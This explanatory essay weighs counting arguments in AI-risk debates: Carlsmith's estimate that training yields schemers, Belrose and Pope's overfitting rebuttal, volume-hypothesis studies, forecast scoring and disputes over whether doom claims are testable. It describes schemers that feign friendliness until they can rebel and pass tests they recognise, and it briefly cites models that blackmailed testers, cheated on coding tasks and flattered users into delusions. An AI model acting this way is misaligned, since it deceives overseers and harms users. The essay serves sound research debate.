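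Carlsmith calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and he wonders whether scheming seems plausible to him partly because the people around him discuss it so much. Based on all his arguments, he estimates about a 25 per cent chance that standard training methods would produce a schemer, if the AI is sophisticated enough to scheme.

### The same argument about overfitting

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think that scheming deserves far less weight. Their paper *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) uses the same reasoning to reach a conclusion known to be false. A network overfits when it memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. To do well on new examples, it must compute a fairly specific function (a rule that assigns an output to every input), whereas to overfit, it can do almost anything on them. By this reasoning, there are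 more ways to overfit, so we should expect SGD to produce networks that overfit. In practice, networks usually generalize, meaning that they also do well on new examples.

Their main example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers to add and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions that assign a sum to every pair. That number has about 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 problems. If we discard every function that gets any of those wrong, the number of functions left still has about 430 million digits. A function picked at random from these would have a one in 19,999 chance of getting any given new problem right, but the trained network generalized.

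Networks can compute the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for failing on examples outside the training set. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing would give 50. A normally trained network scored 98.5 per cent. The poisoned networks' parameters were often close to those of good networks, so SGD had passed near many bad solutions without settling on one.

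Belrose and Pope trace the flaw in the counting argument about schemers to the principle of indifference, which leads to contradictions such as Bertrand's paradox. Michael Huemer's rule of starting from causes might save the argument if an AI had a separate component that stored its goal and drove everything else. They doubt that training produces such a component, and they see goals mainly as a way of summarizing behaviour.

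They illustrate this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. In the frog's world, small black dots are usually flies, so "it wants flies" and "it wants black dots" describe its behaviour equally well. Anyone who counts these as different goals can keep adding more goals without changing anything about the frog. But the two descriptions are no longer equivalent if somebody throws the frog a black pellet, and people who worry about AI's goals are worried about unfamiliar situations like that one.

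Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming can't justify such a low figure by itself, because an outcome can be likely even if an argument for it is bad. They would also need good evidence that training works against schemers.

### Was it reasonable to expect overfitting?

Carlsmith replied that a person who knew nothing about how networks turn out should have given overfitting a substantial probability. Forecasters who try to be open-minded often give substantial probabilities to things that turn out false. He returned to the example of Bob, whose town also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Suppose we learn that Bob went golfing last week, when counting the options would have made the cinema more likely. Carlsmith wasn't sure that this should much change our view of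 where Bob ate.

Bob's golf trip should somewhat change our estimate of whether he ate Chinese food. Suppose we thought it equally likely that Bob picks at random from all the places in town or picks a type of place first, and that he uses the same method for meals and outings. He would go golfing 9 per cent of the time if he picked from all the places, and 33 per cent of the time if he picked a type first. The golf trip is therefore evidence that he picks a type first, and it lowers the probability that he ate Chinese food from 62 to 46 per cent. If this is a fair model, the failure of the overfitting argument weakens the hazy argument about schemers but leaves it with much of its force.

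Carlsmith also asked what people who reject indifference would say about a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. Nobody designed the town to work like a lottery, but without any clues, most of us would still give each resident roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being guilty.

Another reply was that networks generalize because people worked out how to make them do so. The first attempts probably overfitted, and developers found techniques that prevented it. They haven't yet done the same for scheming, so we should expect some failures there too. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones, as Belrose and Pope report, even though they can compute more of the bad functions.

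If the reply is right, it gives more reason to worry about scheming. Developers can detect overfitting by testing the network on examples held out of training. But a capable schemer would try to pass any test it recognized, so trial and error would be a less reliable way to get rid of scheming.

### Counting parameter settings

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose earlier version of the argument Carlsmith cites, responded that functions are the wrong thing to count. Many different parameter settings compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have more settings than complicated ones.

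To see why, suppose that 1,000 bits specify a network and that some function depends on only 100 of them. The other 900 can take any values, so 2^900 settings compute that function. A function that depends on 110 bits has 2^890 settings, or about a thousandth as many. Simpler functions therefore have more settings, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks will generalize when the true rule is simple.

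This makes the argument more coherent but harder to use. Belrose replied that "more parameter settings lead to schemers" is a substantive claim about networks and could easily be false. Nobody can check that claim by listing possible goals, such as making paperclips or staples. Both sides therefore need to know which functions training tends to produce.

Researchers have studied this in small networks, and many favour the volume hypothesis, that networks generalize mainly because good solutions take up much more room than bad ones among the parameter settings that fit the training data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that a region twice as wide as another along every parameter has 2^N times the volume, where N is the number of parameters. With only 1,000 parameters, that is a factor of about 10^301.

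In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues (2020) compared the functions that SGD finds with those one would expect from drawing parameters at random until a network fits the training data. The results were similar for a range of networks, and both methods strongly favoured simple functions.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measured the regions around trained networks and found that overfitted networks occupy smaller ones. They also estimated that random parameters would have a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model. Training produced that model despite those odds. The figure covers only Pythia and its near-copies, not the many other networks that might have been just as good, so it is like the chance of one particular combination winning the lottery.

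SGD also makes a difference, at least when there are few training examples. Experiments with up to 32 examples had found that randomly drawn networks generalize worse than those trained by SGD, but another method, with more data, had supported the volume hypothesis. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tried to explain the conflict. They used 30, 300 or 600 images of handwritten digits or clothes, and three kinds of network in which each parameter could take only two values. They estimated how many parameter settings gave each combination of accuracy on the training images and on new ones. SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank with more training images.

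None of these experiments involved an AI that could scheme, and a preference for simple functions could make scheming either more or less likely. A schemer can have a very simple goal, but it needs extra reasoning to work out when to behave. Carlsmith thinks this extra reasoning probably matters more than the simplicity of the goal. He therefore expects SGD to favour non-schemers if it can move freely between solutions, and he worries more that an AI might pick up a schemer's goal early in training and get stuck with it.

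Belrose and Pope point out that neural networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly. A schemer's behaviour must change sharply, from obedience to rebellion, in response to subtle clues that it can get away with it. Carlsmith doesn't find this kind of argument decisive, because a schemer is still consistent in pursuing the same goal before and after the switch.

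In the comments on Belrose and Pope, a reader raised a video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI learned a simple but wrong goal. They trained the AI on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough for the AI to learn to collect it, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the new levels. Developers could therefore correct the goal easily, but they first had to notice that it was wrong.

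### Legs and friendly AI

The argument came up again on LessWrong in May 2026, this time about whether a superintelligent AI would want to kill us. One writer compared a list of possible goals to a map. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, though Africa is about 14 times its size. Similarly, friendly goals may look rare or common depending on how we reduce very complicated minds to a simple list of goals.

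A commenter replied that friendly goals are rare under almost any way of describing the space of possible goals, unless the description deliberately includes a lot of information about what people value. The commenter argued that if we gave an AI a 50 per cent chance of caring about human happiness because we knew nothing about its goals, we would also have to give a 50 per cent chance to an AI that spends all its time making anime cat-girls. The writer answered that this was "a counting argument about counting arguments". The commenter was counting the ways of describing the space and assuming that what is true of most of them is probably true of the right one.

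The writer is right that the number of descriptions proves nothing, because anyone can invent more. The commenter's point is still a useful check, like trying an antiprediction on several scales. If friendly goals are rare under every description that people can defend, ignorance about training gives us no reason to expect them, and optimism would have to come from something we know about how developers build AI.

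The commenter then suggested a definite measure over all possible parameter settings of a network like GPT-2, an early language model, but with a quadrillion layers. The commenter argued that some settings would make the network superintelligent, and that only a vanishingly small fraction of those would make it friendly. The writer accepted this as a more reasonable starting point but answered with an example from biology.

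Hardly any of the possible genomes that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, and most would produce little more than a blob of brain. Yet most real animals as clever as a mouse have legs, because legs are useful and evolution reliably produces them. This would astonish someone who reasoned only from the number of possible genomes. The writer's point was that we don't know how hard it is to design a training process that produces "don't kill us" just as reliably.

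Legs, like the planets' closely aligned orbits, are common among the actual results even though they are rare among the possible ones. That doesn't show that friendliness will be easy to produce, because a schemer can get a high reward by pretending to be friendly, whereas an animal can't get the benefits of legs by pretending to have them. Selection can also remove a trait it once produced. Dolphins descend from animals that walked on land, and the lineage lost its legs after moving into the sea. Similarly, an AI that is friendly after one kind of training may not stay friendly if developers train it further for something else.

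The two agreed that counting provides some evidence, though the writer thought it deserved less weight the further it gets from how developers train AI. The commenter guessed offhand that a random superintelligent network would have practically no chance of being friendly, that one built from a model trained on human text might have a 20 per cent chance, and that further training might raise this to 50 per cent. Although the commenter was defending counting, these estimates depended almost entirely on how training changes the odds.

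## What these arguments are worth as evidence

An antiprediction is like the commenter's first estimate for friendly AI, made before considering any facts about training. It describes a prior and requires no observations. It can show that a narrow forecast needs support. But once a forecaster offers support, we have to examine it, and the forecast's narrowness doesn't tell us whether that support is good.

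### How evidence overcomes a small prior

In the old UK lottery, the odds against a given ticket winning were 13,983,815 to 1. Suppose a newspaper prints the wrong winning numbers one time in a thousand, with every wrong combination equally likely, and a player sees her numbers in it. If her ticket won, the newspaper had a 99.9 per cent chance of printing her numbers. If it lost, the newspaper would print them only if it made a mistake and the mistake happened to produce her combination, which has a chance of about one in 14 billion. Her numbers are therefore about 14 billion times as likely to be printed if she won, which changes the odds to 999 to 1 in her favour.

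Now suppose she uses an app that scans tickets and wrongly reports a win for one losing ticket in a thousand. If it reports that she has won, the chance that she has is about one in 14,000, because the app reports about 14,000 false wins for every true one. The app and the newspaper are each wrong one time in a thousand, but the newspaper's mistakes hardly ever show her ticket as the winner. Evidence can overcome a tiny prior if it would very rarely have pointed to that particular answer by mistake.

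Forecasts of AI timelines start from less extreme odds. A log-uniform distribution over 1 to 100 years implies an 11 per cent chance that AI arrives three to five years from now, or odds of about 1 to 8. Raising that to 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, requires evidence about 32 times as likely if AI arrives then as if it doesn't. Five independent findings, each twice as likely if AI arrives then, would be enough.

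We can work out from the antiprediction that the forecaster needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 32, but not whether they have it. A critic who accepts the evidence and then lowers the forecast because the window is narrow counts the prior twice, and ends up at 33 per cent instead of 80.

If the evidence turns out to be worthless, the probability goes back to 11 per cent, not to zero. A lack of proof counts against a claim only if proof would probably have turned up by now if the claim were true, so "there is no proof" does not always belong in a list of reasons to reject a claim.

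The same standard applies to the narrow claims of people who make antipredictions. In 2008, Yudkowsky pictured takeoff as "a brain in a box in a basement" that outgrows human society. This picture needed strong support, because a small project with its own computer is only one of many ways to build advanced AI. Gyges argues in *Against Doom & Pause AI* that it now looks wrong, because modern AI needs far more hardware and electricity than a basement can hold, and perhaps five companies do the leading research. "Everyone dies" is also narrower than "people lose control", so a forecaster who is nearly certain that everyone dies needs evidence against all the outcomes in which people lose control and survive.

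How much proof a forecast needs also depends on how we want to use it. Quirk doubts that a superintelligent AI would certainly use its power against people, but thinks nobody should build one whether the chance of that is 10, 50 or 90 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar fallback position in their book. They call a forecast an "easy call" if it becomes obvious from the right angle, and they hope that even unconvinced readers will see that it's "not an easy call that everything is going to be fine". This is much easier to defend than the claim in the book's title, because it only requires that nobody has strong enough evidence of safety.

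### Scoring a wide forecast against a narrow one

Suppose forecaster A uses the log-uniform distribution over 1 to 100 years, and forecaster B puts 80 per cent on years three to five. The logarithmic score compares them by taking the natural logarithm of the probability that each gave to what happened. Someone who was certain and right scores zero, and everyone else scores below zero. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

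| When AI arrives | A's probability | A's score | B's probability | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 3 to 5 | 11% | −2.20 | 80% | −0.22 |
| Any other time | 89% | −0.12 | 20% | −1.61 |

If the true chance of the window is q, B's average lead over A is

q ln(0.80/0.111) + (1 − q) ln(0.20/0.889) = 1.98q − 1.49(1 − q)

This is positive only if q is above about 43 per cent. (The sum counts only whether AI arrives in the window. Scoring the exact date gives the same threshold if B spreads probability within the window, and outside it, in the same proportions as A.)

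B can therefore be very overconfident and still do better than A. If the true chance is 50 per cent, B's figure is 30 percentage points too high, but A's is 39 too low, and B has the better average score, −0.92 against −1.16. If the true chance is 30 per cent, A scores better, −0.74 against −1.19. A wide distribution is a safe choice only for someone who lacks good evidence, because using one when the evidence is good lowers the average score.

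Suppose AI arrives in year four. B gave the window about seven times the probability that A did, so anyone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour B by about seven to one. This doesn't show that 80 per cent was the right figure, since a forecaster who said 60 per cent would have scored nearly as well. Nor does it refute A, who gave the window about a one-in-nine chance. If AI arrives outside the window, the odds favour A by about 4.4 to 1, but that doesn't refute B, who gave that outcome a one-in-five chance.

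Even treating the two as equally trustworthy beforehand may overrate B. If twenty forecasters each pick a different narrow window, one of them will probably be right by luck, and people will remember that one.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a sound forecast can fail. Quirk searched their book for its easy calls and found one about Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived a plane crash in 1972. Anyone would have predicted her death, and that prediction was reasonable because hardly anyone lives through such a crash. Some other calls on Quirk's list have come true, such as that chess programs would not throw away their queens. But Yudkowsky and Soares already knew the results when they chose these examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often such calls succeed.

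A run of forecasts is much more informative than one. If a forecaster makes ten independent forecasts at 80 per cent and only five come true, we have good reason to distrust the forecaster's figures, because a result that bad would happen only about 3 per cent of the time if 80 per cent were right. Advanced AI will arrive for the first time only once, so to test people who forecast it, we need their forecasts of smaller events along the way.

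### The charge that doom can't be tested

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares don't supply such forecasts. The three, who founded the AI company Mechanize, agree that demanding an example of a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable. But they argue that if a theory about how AI learns has no testable consequences for today's weaker systems, nothing can refute it in practice.

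Barnett and colleagues think the evidence so far is against the book. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. They also argued that most of the goals that could produce friendly role-play would have terrible results in a more powerful AI.

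The essay responds with the example of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. She might be generous, or she might be planning to poison everyone. The poisoning theory is implausible without specific evidence of a plot, even though one could claim that most possible goals that involve sharing cookies aren't generous.

This is a good objection to counting goals, but it works so well for cookies because we have a lot of experience with colleagues. People have shared food at work countless times, and almost none of them poisoned anyone, even when they could have got away with it. We have no such record of AI systems that could have defeated humanity and chose not to. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K.'s line-by-line reply to that essay, makes this point by arguing that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model would gain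 nothing by trying.

If hostile and friendly AIs would both behave well while they are too weak to win, good behaviour is nearly as likely from either, so it should hardly change anyone's mind about whether an AI is hostile. That weakens the essay's argument from everyday experience, but it also means that good behaviour can't confirm anyone's fears.

The two sides also disagree about bad behaviour by AI models. The book's online appendix presents cases as fitting a theory of "alien drives", including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users into delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that these cases are rare and fit "human drives" better, because people do all these things too. S.K. counters with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed a persona obsessed with spirals, which is harder to describe as human.

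The essay's alternative has the same weakness that the essay finds in the book. People have done nearly every kind of harm, so almost any misbehaviour by an AI can count as humanlike. To test the theories against each other, someone would have to write down beforehand what each implies about the next model, including how often each kind of misbehaviour should occur.

People seldom do this. A critic quoted by Bensinger describes trying and failing to arrange a bet with Soares about AI risk. Someone else had tried to get Yudkowsky to bet and, as far as the critic could remember, got only a wager on how long AI would take to solve a challenge based on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The critic found this weak and barely related to the risk. A bet on mathematics can test beliefs about how fast AI improves but not about what an AI will want.

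Several readers of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* defended arguments that don't rest on experiments. One wrote that dangerous behaviour may not appear until models are very capable, and that when researchers produce it in a small test, critics call the test artificial. This is a fair reason to take an untested danger seriously, but it hardly justifies being almost certain of one, since an untested argument may contain mistakes that nobody has had a chance to find.

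### When a long list of arguments survives every reply

The blogger 1a3orn makes a related complaint in the essay "On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom". According to Gyges's summary, 1a3orn thinks people believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is compelling than because of any particular argument. Gyges concludes from this that having many arguments is no merit in itself, and so tries to recommend only objections to doom that barely overlap. Gyges adds that if any one of these objections were wrong, the case for doom would be considerably stronger.

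The arithmetic of disjunctions provides a check for this problem. Five independent routes with a 20 per cent chance each give a total of 67 per cent. If research rules out one route, the total should fall to 59 per cent, and if it rules out three, to 36 per cent. The total falls by less at first if the routes share a cause. If a forecaster's total never changes as routes are ruled out, the forecaster probably did not derive it from the routes.

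According to Gyges, two discoveries should have made doom look less likely: strong AI needs too many resources to appear in a random basement, and developers can convey human values to a language model fairly easily. Gyges saw no change in the pessimists' position and concluded that they don't base it on evidence.

That conclusion is premature, because other evidence from the same years may have supported the opposite view. Some pessimists reply that modern training methods made the problem worse by producing systems whose inner workings developers barely understand and can't directly control. They also note that many people who now call their view untestable used to say that advanced AI wasn't coming at all. Both points are relevant, but a pessimist who relies on them should say how far each discovery moved their estimate, including the reassuring ones.

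### A predictable end with an unpredictable path

The main defence against the charge that these arguments are untestable is that one can sometimes predict where a process will end without predicting how it gets there. The middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about an AI that kills everyone. According to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, the story isn't a prediction, because even aShort sequence of plausible turns is very unlikely to happen as told. *Resources for Part II* argues that the ending is more predictable because many other paths also lead there.

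Yudkowsky had made a similar point in *Belief in Intelligence*, where a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, because the friend plans well and knows the streets.

The example is convincing, but it assumes that the friend wants to go to the airport. Without that assumption, we can infer only that an excellent driver will probably reach wherever he is going. People who expect doom often use chess in the same way, since we can be sure that Stockfish will beat us even though we can't foresee its moves. But we know that Stockfish is built to win, and the rules of chess make its win our loss. Critics ask why all AIs should count as one player and all people as another, why the AI should want to win, and whether winning would mean killing people or just owning more than they do. The analogies are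 much stronger evidence that a superintelligence could defeat us than that it would try.

Some natural processes have predictable ends. An atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but the chance that it lasts an hour is only about one in 10^18. We know this because physicists have measured how quickly other atoms of the same kind decay. Chemists can also predict the end state of many reactions whose intermediate stages they can hardly observe.

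These forecasts come from theories that people have tested on other cases, and such theories usually predict intermediate stages too. Climate scientists can't forecast the weather two months ahead, but a model that predicts the climate of 2100 also gives figures for 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can calculate where it should appear in the sky before then. It's reasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares which features of AI in the next few years their theory predicts, though it would be unfair to ask them to predict everything about it.

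Some of the claims in this dispute are much easier to test than others.

| Claim | What would count against it | When anyone could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff will not last between a week and a century | A takeoff that lasts two years | After takeoff |
| At least one of several routes will lead to a catastrophe by 2070 | Closing routes, or reaching 2071 safely | Partly before 2070 |
| If anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die | People who survive one | Only after somebody builds one |
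| Developers can't predict what a trained AI will want | Correct forecasts of how new models act in unfamiliar situations | Now |
| Developers can make AI safe by fixing problems as they appear | Fixes that work on weak models but fail on stronger ones | With each new model |

The last claim is the essay's own. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to go through a long stage in which they can resist control only in some circumstances, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They think developers will be able to notice and correct problems during that stage. This prediction could also turn out to be wrong, for example if models learned to hide the problems, so it is useful to compare it with the claim about what developers can't predict. Testing those two claims now would tell us more about the third than arguing over whether the third is scientific.

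Commenters on LessWrong have argued about whether untestability is always mutual. One view is that if pessimists and optimists expect the same events until the end, neither theory can be tested against the other, and the pessimists deserve no special blame. The opposing view is that a theory compatible with every colour of sky is worse than one that requires a blue sky. The logarithmic score partly supports both views. Two theories that give an observation the same probability get the same score for it, whatever probabilities they give to other observations. But a theory that spreads its probability over many possible observations will score worse than one that concentrated it on the right one, just as A scores worse than B when AI arrives in year four.

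### Who went looking for the routes

Even if every argument on a list is testable, the list may be lopsided because of who wrote it. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023), a forecaster who put the chance of doom by 2070 at around 10 per cent, explains why estimates such as 80 per cent make him uneasy. One reason is that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community has put the same effort into finding arguments that it isn't.

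Forecasters who discussed this with him compared it to religious apologetics. People who find the case for a religion absurd rarely devote their careers to refuting it, so believers end up with better-prepared answers to almost any objection. Similarly, an engineer who thinks the risk from AI is one in a million will work on something else. One side's published arguments will then look much stronger to a fair-minded newcomer, whether or not that side is right. The forecasters accepted that true theories can also have well-prepared defenders, since defenders of evolution have ready answers to creationists.

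Suppose there are equally many good arguments to find on each side, and finding one takes five years of work. If one side puts in a total of 100 years of work and the other puts in ten, the first will have 20 arguments and the second will have two. The difference comes entirely from the effort, so the number of arguments isn't evidence about which side is right.

One reader replied to Sempere that extra effort matters less as a debate gets older. Ten times as much work makes a big difference when people are looking for their tenth argument, but not when they are looking for their thousandth, and by then anyone can examine the arguments directly. The reader also thought that people worried about AI look for flaws in their own reasoning more than apologists do, and that social pressure outside their community favors arguments against the risk. On this view, many people have looked for such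 arguments, but mostly for ones that would win a conversation at work.

Some of the deeper criticism has come from people who take the risk seriously. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists gaps in the standard argument and possible replies, including gaps its author thinks someone could probably fill. Lists like this weaken Sempere's point, but a few of them don't offset years of work by full-time researchers.

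The selection effect can't weaken an argument that a reader has checked and found sound. It matters more for a disjunctive argument, because the total depends on which routes people thought of and on rough guesses about each. Another of Sempere's readers noted that there are also many ways for an AI's takeover attempt to fail and for people to defend themselves. A single obstacle, such as the AI's need for a well-equipped laboratory, could block several routes at once. Someone who had spent years listing obstacles instead of routes might well reach a much lower figure.

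We can allow for this by estimating separately how far to trust the argument. Sempere suggests asking whether a model's concepts are sound and what the risk would be if they weren't. Suppose an argument implies a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, but we give it only an even chance of being sound and would otherwise put the risk at 5 per cent. The overall risk is then 47.5 per cent. This is still high, and it depends heavily on how much we trust the argument, which is hard to judge after a one-sided search.

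### Yudkowsky's three questions

*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* ends with three questions that Yudkowsky uses to judge how strong his predictions are. His claim that takeoff will not last between a week and a century is a good example to apply them to.

He first asks, "What do you think you know, and why do you think you know it?" He knows how many operations a processor performs in a week and in a century, but not how many a takeoff needs. His confidence comes mostly from the very wide limits he allows for that number, and he has no evidence for those limits.

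Next, Yudkowsky asks himself how worried he is that the prediction will fail and he'll have to write an excuse. If takeoff lasted 18 months, for example, the excuse could easily be that the AI had to wait for new training runs and chips were scarce. Anyone who can write the excuse that easily in advance should be worried, and should lower their confidence now. But the question measures only how strongly someone believes the prediction, so an overconfident forecaster won't feel worried. That may be why he then asks why the belief is so strong.

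Finally, he imagines that nature answers his clever analysis with "So what?", and asks how indignant he would feel. He would be very indignant if Mars began to orbit the Sun in squares, and somewhat less so if banks began to charge negative interest on loans. A reader soon replied that negative interest had already happened, at least for a short while, and linked to a newspaper report from the day after the post. The orbit of Mars follows from laws that astronomers have tested for centuries, whereas the rule about interest was only a strong pattern in how banks behaved. An 18-month takeoff would break no law of physics, and because nobody has ever seen a takeoff, it would not break an observed pattern either.
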